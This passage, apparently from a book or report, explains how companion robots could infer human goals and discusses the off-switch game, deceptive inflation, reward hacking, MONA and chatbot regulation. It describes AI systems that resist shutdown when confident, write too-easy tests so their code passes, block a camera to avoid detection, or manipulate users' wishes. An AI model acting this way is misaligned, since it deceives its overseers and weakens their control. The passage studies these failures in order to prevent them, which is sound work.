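If she keeps a straight face, the probability falls to 0.38.

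Each independent smile multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, so ten of them would raise the probability to 0.97. Ten in a row would be unusual, though. A suggestion that serves her goals gets about seven smiles in ten attempts, and seven smiles with three straight faces raise the probability only to 0.69.

If she smiles either every time or not at all, depending on whether she has decided to be nice to the robot that evening, ten smiles are no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.58.

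Now suppose the robot learns to draw smiles whatever it does, so that a smile has probability 0.7 whether or not the robot is helping. A smile then leaves the probability that it is helping at 0.5. A robot rewarded for smiles would benefit, because it now gets more smiles for actions that don't help, while a robot that uses smiles as evidence would only lose a source of information. But this is true only if the robot updates its estimates of how likely a smile is when it changes its behaviour. If it went on using 0.7 for helping and 0.5 for not helping, ten smiles that it had asked for would raise its probability that it was helping from 0.5 to 0.97. The developer no longer has to write a perfect reward, but she needs a good model of how the woman reacts.

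### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a common formula for reading human behaviour as evidence. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option she chose, and the sum runs over all her options c′, including c. The function r is one possible account of what she wants. The grounding, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, because r can score behaviour but not a button press. The number β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she nearly always chooses the best option.

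For example, a woman switches off a robot that is vacuuming. Her options were to switch it off, which makes it stop, or to do nothing, which lets it carry on. She may want quiet, in which case carrying on is worth −2 to her, or a clean floor, in which case it is worth 1. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 if she wanted quiet and 0.27 if she wanted a clean floor. If the robot initially assigned the two explanations equal probability, the probability that she wants quiet rises to 0.77. With β = 0.1, which describes someone who presses buttons almost at random, it rises only to 0.54.

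| What the person does | Her options | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | The two that she saw | The one she picked is better |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing it | Her way is better than most others |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Every push she could have given | The corrected movement is better than those that other pushes would have produced |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or nothing | Stopping is better than carrying on |
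| Praises or scolds | Praise, or scolding | The robot did better, or worse, than she expected |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Behaviour that fits her words is better than behaviour that fits other words |

A robot can learn about a person's goal from the instructions the person could have given but didn't. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can also learn from what people have already done to a room. If shoes are lined up by the door, somebody put them there and probably wants them there.

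The robot combines several clues by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues state that this requires the clues to be independent of one another once the reward is fixed, and ten polite smiles are not. A smile also fits the formula badly because the formula is for choices between robot behaviours, and a person who smiles is often not making such a choice.

### The assistance game

A woman who knows that the robot is learning from her may change her behaviour to help it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game, now often called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. She knows θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value was at the start. At each step, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose their actions,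 a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The robot's payoff is therefore the benefit to her, but no sensor measures that benefit, so the robot has to infer θ from what she does. It does not take on her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch her some without wanting to drink it.

The human has a reason to teach the robot because both players gain when it understands θ. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so she slightly prefers paperclips if θ is 0.52. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

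| What she makes | Value | What the robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Two paperclips would be her best choice if she were alone. But a robot that initially considered every θ equally likely would conclude from that choice that θ averages 0.75, and would make far too many paperclips. She does better to give up 0.04 and show that she has almost no preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot. Designers should therefore expect people to adjust their behaviour for the robot's benefit, as the museum visitors did when they exaggerated their expressions for a program they thought was watching.

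This makes the robot's inference harder. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot can infer from an action depends on the person's entire policy, meaning what she would have done in every other case. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot can learn from this only if it knows what she would have made with a stronger preference.

Solving these games is also difficult. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons, and around ten or fewer possible values of θ. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible values, but somebody still has to define them, and a robot cannot infer a wish that they leave out.

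### The designer's reward as a clue

Writing a reward function is also something a person does, so the robot can treat the result as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. A stated reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. Their model is

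P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the true reward. If two possible true rewards call for the same behaviour in training, the stated reward cannot show which of them the designer meant.

The researchers tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and trains it on a map of dirt and grass. She forgets about lava, which covers 5% of the test map. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it. A second robot, which samples many possible true rewards and plans for the worst of them, entered the lava much less often, even without a lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the familiar types,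 because lava could then be classified as a target.

The same reasoning applies to a reward for smiles. Suppose the developer tested a robot that could only tell jokes or give reminders. "Count every smile" and "count only smiles that the robot has not asked for" would have led to the same behaviour, so either could be the intended reward. The robot later discovers that it can say "smile for the camera", which is worth 0.95 under the first reward and 0 under the second. A joke is worth 0.8 under both, so the robot tells the joke because its worst case is better.

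A robot that plans for the worst case also misses unexpected benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava, and they suggest that robots ask the designer further questions. They also assume that designers make simple, random errors, but a whole industry that mistakes engagement for benefit is making a systematic error.

### When does a robot leave its off switch alone?

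A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. The robot in the paper can act at once, which is worth U to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

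If she always decides correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose a plan is worth 5 if it suits the woman and −5 if it doesn't. Let p be the robot's probability that it suits her, and e the probability that she gives the wrong answer. Then

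value of acting = 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

value of asking = 5p(1 − e) − 5(1 − p)e = 5p − 5e

| Robot's probability that the plan suits her | Acts at once | Asks, and she is never wrong | Asks, and she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

When p is at least 0.5, asking is better only if e is less than 1 − p. In other words, the robot should ask as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

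advantage of asking = σ² × k − |μ| × q

Here k is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and q is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her answers don't depend on the plan's value, k is 0 and the robot has no reason to wait.

The paper's example is a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A companion robot for a woman with dementia is a harder case. By the same calculation, a confident robot would ignore her attempt to switch it off, but her family may want the switch to work anyway. They would then need a switch that the robot cannot disable. Her approval can also be unreliable, because if the robot can talk her into saying yes to anything, her answer no longer carries information about the plan.

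Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants would keep it asking, but would also make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information about U might disable its switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

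### Learning what people's faces mean

A real robot needs a source for numbers like 0.7 and 0.5. Cui and colleagues trained their system, EMPATHIC, on recordings of people who watched a simulated taxi and were paid according to its earnings. Because the taxi's score showed whether each event was good or bad for the viewer, the researchers could train a neural network to predict the score from movements of the face and head. The network received no information about the road, so it could in principle work with other tasks.

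The network ranked the three kinds of object significantly better than chance (p = .0024) on recordings kept out of training, though these came from the same 17 people as the training recordings. In a live test with ten new people, a program began with every ranking equally likely, updated the probabilities based on each viewer's facial reactions, and drove according to the most likely ranking. It earned more than random driving with nine of them. With seven, its final ranking led to the best possible driving, though it reached a confident answer with only three. Because of the pandemic, the test was informal, and the researchers recruited friends at home without paying them. Those viewers may have reacted less because they had no money at stake.

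The researchers then applied the network to a robot arm sorting rubbish. The arm's reward was 2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and −1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight prepared sequences. The network's ranking of the sequences, averaged across viewers, had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = .034). So the network's training on faces in one task carried over to another, at least for the original participants.

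Smiles were poor evidence because they did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events, though they made up a large share of the viewers' gestures. Frowns and nods were more informative. Cui and colleagues note that several earlier systems treated every smile as approval.

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had earlier combined facial expressions with a button. Their program chose grips for a simulated hand, and the user pressed the button whenever it chose wrongly. With a new object in each of 15 rounds, the program needed an average of 137 button presses if it could see the user's face and 624 if it could not. It learned to keep changing grips until the user looked pleased, in effect waiting for permission. But the test involved only one user, who was trained and deliberately expressive. The program that could not see the face also knew each object only by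 an identity number, so nothing it had learned could help it with a new one.

Both systems had a reliable record of what was good, the taxi's score for one and the button for the other. A developer has no such record for loneliness. Even if the robot learned to recognise when the woman is pleased, the developer would still need evidence about how being pleased relates to the goal.

### What if the model of the person is wrong?

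A robot that treats ten polite smiles as independent evidence will be 97% sure that it is helping, when the smiles support only 58% confidence. It will then have little reason to ask the person, so the protection in the off-switch game weakens just when she needs it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

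More observations of the same kind may not correct the error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a system cannot learn both what people value and how they make decisions without further assumptions. If a woman leaves her tablets in the pillbox, she may have forgotten them or decided against taking them. The box looks the same in both cases, but the robot should remind her in the first and respect her decision in the second.

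One reply is to make the robot uncertain about its model too. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the woman smiles at everything and 90% that her smiles are independent, with the original chances of 0.7 and 0.5. Ten smiles in a row then raise the probability that it is helping to only 0.55, because by far the most likely explanation is that she smiles at everything. This works only if the developer anticipated that she might smile out of politeness. The developer also needs some evidence from outside the model, such as a pill count or a conversation with the woman about why she skipped a dose.

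People may also mislead a robot on purpose. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different goals. A daughter who wants more reminders has a reason to exaggerate how much they matter, since the robot weighs her wishes against her mother's. In the game the paper analyses, people show their preferences by making choices that affect their own payoffs, so they lose something by lying. The researchers explore how far this discourages lying. A thumbs-up button provides little such discouragement, because people give up almost nothing by pressing it.

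### What if she cannot see what the robot did?

A robot hand in front of a ball fooled careful judges because they saw only the camera's view. In Lang and colleagues' mathematical model of such cases, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and gives feedback based on that belief. Ordinary training from human feedback treats this feedback as if the person had seen everything, so the system learns to do whatever looks best to them.

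Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better than the best policy would, and people overestimate it more. In overjustification, people underestimate the system less than they would the best policy, but the real result is worse. Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole hour with a supervisor explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's. A care robot might likewise spend the evening writing reports to the daughter instead of talking to her mother. They prove that if each situation always looks the same to the person, and the best-looking policy is not the best one, it must have at least one of these faults.

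The natural reply is that the robot's model of the person should include what she could see. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues with simulated people, training that accounted for the limited view found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never found it. They attribute one of the three successes to luck. They also had to tell the program exactly what the simulated people believed, which a developer would have to estimate for each user. They prove that small errors in that estimate cause only small errors in the result when the feedback contains enough information to identify the goal.

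Approval often doesn't provide enough evidence to identify the goal. Suppose a robot sends the daughter the message "tablets done" both when it has watched her mother swallow them and when it has only heard the pillbox open. The daughter thinks the two equally likely, and her ratings show that the message is worth 5 to her on average. Swallowing could be worth 10 and opening the box 0, or each could be worth 5. Both explanations fit her ratings, and no number of further ratings will show which is right. A robot that adopts the second explanation has no reason to check whether her mother swallowed the tablets.

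Lang and colleagues suggest including some judgements from people who have seen everything, which cost more, or letting people question the system about what happened. The second remedy requires truthful answers from the system, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee. For the tablets, a simpler solution is to send different messages in the two cases.

### What if the robot changes what she wants?

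The original assistance game fixes θ at the start, and Lang and colleagues also assume a person's goals stay the same. A companion robot that talks to someone every day could change those goals, and would then have a way to score well without understanding the person.

Suppose the woman now values calls with her daughter far more than chats with the robot, but would come to prefer the chats if the robot steered her towards them for a year.

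| What the robot encourages | Value according to her wishes now | Value according to the wishes she would have in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with her daughter | 6 | 6 |
| Chats with the robot | 2 | 8 |

A robot that aims to satisfy her future wishes will encourage chats, since 8 is more than 6. Better inference does not help, because the robot would do this even if it predicted those wishes perfectly. If it judged everything by her present wishes, it would encourage calls. But that rule can also trap people in their present wishes. A recent widower may want only to be left alone, but be glad a year later that somebody took him to a choir.

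Under a stricter rule, the robot would explain how a plan might change a person and go ahead only if she agreed now and was also likely to be glad later. The choir could pass if the widower agreed to try it. The chats would probably fail, because few mothers would agree to a plan that would make them care less about their daughters' calls. The rule works only if the robot explains the plan honestly, and it blocks changes that people can appreciate only afterwards. Asking permission for every small influence would also be tiring, so someone has to decide which changes need it.

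## How should the goal of a companion robot be written?

Before a developer can write the robot's goal, someone has to decide whose view of the good it should serve. Suppose that in March the older woman asked the robot to insist that she take her tablets, because she knows she puts them off. One evening in November, she tells it to forget the tablets and tell her a joke. That is her present request, but if she thought it over, she would probably stand by what she said in March. Her doctor also wants her to take the tablets, and judges her well-being by a standard that doesn't depend on what she asks for.

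A user's present request, her considered wish and an outside standard of her good usually agree, so a developer can often avoid choosing among them. Each has a weakness that matters when they disagree. Her present request is easy to record, but the robot can easily influence it. Her considered wish is closer to what she would call her own good, but no sensor records it, and a robot that guesses at it may attribute to her wishes that suit its maker. An outside standard, such as a pill count or a loneliness questionnaire, is harder for the robot to influence but can miss what she cares about. For example, her doctor may prefer a drug that adds a year to her life, while she would rather be alert enough to play cards.

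### When the companion shapes the wishes

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that developers usually treat a person's goals as stable, fixed in advance and independent of the machine. A long relationship with a companion undermines all three assumptions. They define socioaffective alignment as fitting an AI system to human goals while allowing for the influence that the system and its user have on each other. In the corresponding failure, which they call "social reward hacking", a system uses social cues to shape what a person wants or perceives, and so gains a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation, while harming the person's long-term well-being. This can happen without the company or the user intending it.

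Kirk and colleagues take their outside standard from a psychological theory that says people need competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). Each need raises a question about the robot. Should it finish the user's crossword, or hold back so that she keeps the skill? Is she still making her own choices if she takes most of her advice from it? Does its company make up for a lack of human contact, or make her less inclined to seek any? The needs can also conflict. If she refuses to see a neighbour, for example, respecting her autonomy may leave her lonelier. The paper is conceptual and gives no rule for trading one need against another.

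Her considered judgement isn't a perfect safeguard either. Ifländer and colleagues describe how a person's emotional responses can gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than her own history. Since feelings direct attention, she may not notice what she has stopped caring about. What she said before the robot arrived is better evidence of that, though she is entitled to change her mind.

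### The charge of paternalism

A robot that holds an adult to her better judgement can seem to treat her like a child. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions and found that some resented such protection. One said that ChatGPT's tone changed when a safety system took over the conversation. The participant felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling" and likened the experience to a punishment. Another preferred fixed banners with legal and medical warnings, which did not change the conversation.

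Eom and colleagues recruited through Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, so these users may be more attached to their companions than most. Their complaint still matters for designing a goal. If the robot turns cold whenever the woman mentions feeling low, she may stop mentioning it, and the robot would lose the warning sign that the safety measure was meant to catch.

One reply to the charge is that any robot will influence her wishes. A robot rewarded for smiles also steers her evenings, without anyone having asked her. A better reply is that a robot following the March instruction is carrying out her plan, not the developer's. Kirk and colleagues likewise suggest that a companion could use information and rational persuasion to help people change, if they want such help.

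Neither reply justifies overruling a competent adult who has reconsidered. The robot should remind her, explain why the tablets matter and accept her decision if she still refuses. It could also ask her the next morning whether she wants to keep the March instruction, since she is more likely to judge it calmly then than when she is tired and wants a joke. A young child or a person with advanced dementia may be unable to give a considered view, so the outside standard has to count for more in their case. Someone who knows the person should apply that standard, rather than the company that sells the robot, which has an interest in the answer.

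### Family, care provider and seller

Other people have goals for the robot too. The daughter wants to hear about every low mood, but her mother would rather keep some private. A care home wants quiet evenings, but a resident can be quiet because she is content or because she has given up asking. If the robot treats all these wishes as one person's, it will learn a compromise that none of them chose.

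It is simpler to decide in advance who controls what. The woman could choose what the robot reports to her daughter, except in an emergency. The care home could set safety limits, such as forbidding the robot to unlock the front door. Ifländer and colleagues point out that a companion can also harm people who never use it, for example by weakening a user's ties with her family. The daughter can fairly object to a robot that talks her mother out of calling, even though she has no right to three calls a week.

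The seller's goal is the hardest to keep out of the reward because the seller writes it. Eom and colleagues argue that many companion companies in effect sell continuity, because people have to keep paying to keep the relationship. Such a company profits from reliance whether or not it is good for the user. The company can also end the relationship by changing its product. One participant said a change of model felt as though the companion was "being ripped out of my arms". A goal that covers only conversations doesn't address such changes, so a developer should also write down what the company owes the woman if it changes or withdraws the robot.

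### Why adding up the measures can fail

Once the developer knows what should count, the obvious next step is to add the measures together. She could give each action the score

score = chance of a smile + w × benefit

where w is the weight on benefit. In the original example, jokes had a smile chance of 0.8 and a benefit of 1, prompts to call had 0.4 and 5, and medicine reminders had 0.1 and 6.

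| Weight w | Joke | Prompt to call | Reminder | What the robot does every evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Tells jokes |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.30 | Prompts her to call |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.90 | 3.10 | Gives reminders |

Jokes and calls tie when 0.8 + w = 0.4 + 5w, so w = 0.1. Calls and reminders tie when 0.4 + 5w = 0.1 + 6w, so w = 0.3. Below 0.1 the robot always jokes, between 0.1 and 0.3 it always prompts calls, and above 0.3 it always gives reminders. No other weight produces a mixture, because a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. At the two ties, all mixtures of the tied actions score the same. The developer can therefore use w to change which action the robot repeats, but not to make it vary its actions.

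She could avoid this by setting requirements. The robot would have to give every reminder that is due, prompt three calls a week, and spend the remaining evenings on whatever the woman enjoys. If reminders are due on two evenings a week and the calls take up three others, two evenings are left for jokes.

In the original example, repeats keep their full value, so a week of reminders is still the best policy. That makes no sense if she needs only two. The last column below instead assumes that reminders after the second and calls after the third are worth nothing.

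| Policy for one week | Expected smiles | Benefit if repeats are worth as much | Benefit if extra reminders and calls are worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes only | 5.6 | 7 | 7 |
| Calls only | 2.8 | 35 | 15 |
| Reminders only | 0.7 | 42 | 12 |
| Two reminders, three calls, two evenings of jokes | 3.0 | 29 | 29 |

The weighted score also works if it includes diminishing returns. If the benefit in the formula falls to zero after the second reminder and the third call, any w above 0.14 gives the same week as the requirements. But weights are harder to use safely in practice, because the developer must know how much good each further call or reminder does, whereas she can write a requirement with only a rough idea of how many are enough.

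Requirements have faults too. A strict requirement takes precedence over everything below it, so the robot might interrupt a call from the hospital to deliver a reminder that could have waited ten minutes. Two requirements can also conflict, and the developer must then rank them. A requirement can also be a proxy. A robot that must achieve three calls can dial the daughter's number and let the woman hang up. If it only has to suggest three calls, she can decline, and the developer learns from her refusals that three may be the wrong number.

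### Making requirements part of training

Engineers call this constrained optimisation: the system maximises one quantity while keeping others above or below set levels. Suppose the robot is to maximise smiles while its average benefit stays at 3 or more an evening, with the original numbers. The usual method starts with a weight λ on benefit and adjusts it as the robot learns:

new λ = λ + η × (3 − average benefit)

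Here η is a small step size, and λ never falls below 0. λ rises when the robot tells too many jokes, because average benefit drops below 3, and falls when it prompts too many calls. It settles around 0.1, where jokes and calls score equally, and the robot divides its evenings equally between them. The requirement therefore leads to a single mixture, which the fixed weight could not do, with an average benefit of 3 and a smile chance of 0.6.

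Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints in the other direction, to keep a system from pursuing a measure too far. They trained a small language model on everyday dialogue with more than one automatic reward. Raising a reward beyond a certain level made the replies worse on a separate evaluation. Training the model to reach those levels without going past them prevented much of the decline. The developer of a companion robot would have to find the right level for her own measure, such as the number of smiles in an evening. The separate evaluation was also automatic, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show that people were better off.

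### Staying close to behaviour that people trust

Another approach is to penalise the robot for departing from a policy that people have already found acceptable. As the overoptimisation curves showed, the usual penalty can have much the same effect as stopping training early, and it can fail when the reward has extreme errors. Part of the problem is that the penalty normally measures changes in the words a chatbot chooses at each point in a conversation. Small changes in wording each evening can add up to a large change in the woman's life, such as a habit of staying in.

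Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised changes in how often a system reaches each situation, using the chi-squared divergence from their guarantee. This prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four realistic settings, including training a language model. Nobody has a full list of the situations a companion encounters with its user, so a developer would have to estimate the penalty. Any such method also preserves the faults of the policy it starts from, so if the trusted chatbot already answers goodbyes with "leaving already?", the penalty will help to keep that habit.

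Stopping training early doesn't require a trusted policy, but the developer must know when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues devised a rule that, given a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, stops training while the true reward is still certain to be rising. The rule is cautious, so it may forgo real improvements. A developer who uses smiles as a proxy for relief of loneliness also has no obvious way to set the limit, because it is hard to know how far the two differ.

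### Aiming for enough

A developer can also give the robot a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. If the target is three calls a week, the robot gets no reward for a fourth and has no reason to press for it. But a target doesn't always make a system stop. Suppose each call has an 80% chance of reaching the daughter and the robot can't tell whether it did. The chance of at least three successful calls is 51% after three attempts, 82% after four and 94% after five, so a robot rewarded for being sure it has met the target will keep dialling.

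Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a way to limit the effort as well. The system takes a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the trusted policy) / q

Suppose the trusted robot makes the woman feel guilty for leaving in 1 conversation out of 1,000. If the new robot picks from the top tenth, it will do so in at most 1 in 100. A robot that always took the highest-scoring action might do it every time. This proven guarantee is useful because the developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. The drawback is that a very good action also becomes at most ten times as likely. The guarantee also doesn't help if the harm is so serious that even 1 case in 100 is too many.

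### Judging each step by foresight

Some harmful strategies take several steps. For example, the robot might remark on Monday that the neighbour talks too much. On Thursday the woman doesn't invite the neighbour in, and she spends two more hours with the robot. If the robot earns reward for time spent with her, ordinary reinforcement learning can credit Monday's remark for those two extra hours.

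Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind designed *MONA* to break this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training judges a step by all the discounted reward that follows it, while MONA judges it by

r₁ + a₁

where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer looks ahead, but the outcomes themselves never feed back to the step. Monday's remark earns only what the overseer thinks of it on Monday.

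In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to write tests that were too easy so that its program would pass. In another experiment, a simulated agent could block a camera with one box so that it could push more boxes without being detected. It learned to do this with ordinary training but not with MONA.

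Setting γ to 0 got the praised robot out of the hallway but also stopped it from planning ahead. In MONA, the overseer's approval restores some of that foresight, but the system can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to recognise its steps as good. The method also doesn't prevent one-step tricks. Asking for a smile earns its reward immediately, so only an overseer who disapproves of asking will discourage it.

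### What developers say they want

Chai's stated aim was to optimise its chatbots for engagement. Two companies whose general assistants also serve as companions now describe their aims differently. OpenAI (2025), in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, wrote that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But return visits are a form of engagement, and a lonely person may return every day to a companion that is making things worse.

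OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter people. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties. Under it, the models should support a user's connections with other people, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion, and should avoid language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer to the standard of considered wishes. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. The test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude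 for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping the person find other sources of it.

OpenAI mainly names outcomes to avoid, such as isolation, while Anthropic also gives a test that can permit heavy use if the user would approve of it. Anthropic's test is more flexible, but it relies more on the model's judgement of what a person would approve of, and a companion may have shaped that approval. Both documents describe intended behaviour but don't give the weights in a reward, and a model can fail to behave as its developer describes, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

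Some lawmakers doubt such statements. *SB 867* (2026), an analysis of a bill on toys by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states flatly that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are "designed to boost engagement" and links sycophancy to this design. There is good evidence that thumbs-up signals can produce flattery, but it doesn't establish that the companies were aiming for engagement.

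### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. According to the committee's analysis, an operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the companion must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

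New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from the New York Governor's Office, describes a similar duty to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and a requirement to remind users, including adults, every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

These duties restrict what a companion says and does in certain cases, but not what it is rewarded for. A company could train a chatbot to maximise minutes of use and still comply with every duty. For example, the older woman's robot might talk to her for 20 minutes ten times a day without ever reaching three continuous hours.

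### The bans on chatbot toys

California and New York have gone further for children, after testers found that some AI toys discussed sex or helped the testers find dangerous objects. California's SB 867, signed on 10 September 2026, bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". An earlier version covered toys for children under 18. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, 23ABC reports, and ends on 1 January 2031.

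Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, according to Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years* (2026). The ban covers toys for children of 12 and under. ConsumerAffairs explains that it doesn't cover a doll with a recorded phrase, because a toy counts as an AI companion only if it imitates a continuing relationship. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without having to prove that anyone was injured.

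Supporters of the bans often base their case on the toys' objective. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California told the committee that experts increasingly warn of chatbots designed to maximise engagement instead of healthy development. Ilana Beller of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted by Common Dreams, says that the technology in these toys exists "to maximize user engagement and profit". But the bans apply whatever the objective is. A toy that could sustain a relationship with a child would be illegal whether it begged her to stay or encouraged her to go and play with her brother.

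Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes essentially this objection, calling the policy overly broad and saying that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology. The Toy Association, which represents toy makers, opposes moratoriums, favours studying the products' safety and has written guidelines for manufacturers. In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio, which makes AI toys, says that "parents are always in the driver's seat". California's retailers argued more narrowly that a shop should be liable only if it knows that a toy breaks the law.

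The objection has some force, because in the school trial a robot rewarded for both engagement and signs of learning taught children more words, and a similar robot sold as a toy could fall under the bans. But an inspector can check whether a doll holds conversations much more easily than they can find out what its maker rewarded in training. Parental controls don't solve that problem, because they let a parent limit the hours of use but don't show what the robot was rewarded for.

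A temporary ban is easier to defend if someone uses the time to learn which toys help. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, the sponsor's office describes a task force of state agencies that would study the risks, but the Assembly's printed text of the bill does not create one.

The users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed rejected both prohibition and a complete lack of regulation, and several supported age limits in principle. They disagreed about enforcement. One objected to handing over a name and birth date, and another, who worked with teenagers, doubted that age checks were a convincing safeguard.

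### China and the European Union

China has come closer to regulating the objective itself. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its rules on human-like AI services, which it adopted in 2026. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, which providers could not obstruct. A companion that answered a goodbye with "one more thing" might have broken that last rule. Another clause barred services that imitate an older user's relatives, so the robot could not have used the daughter's voice to get smiles. A ban on design goals is hard to enforce if a company keeps its goals private, but it forces the company to be careful about how it defines success in writing.

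Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can't escape liability by showing that it never asked for longer conversations. Significant harm is harder to establish. Jessie's most effective reply held people for about 80 extra seconds, which a court is unlikely to call significant. Eom and colleagues argue that the Act fits companions poorly because it was written mainly for systems that perform tasks, while harm from a relationship builds up over weeks or months.

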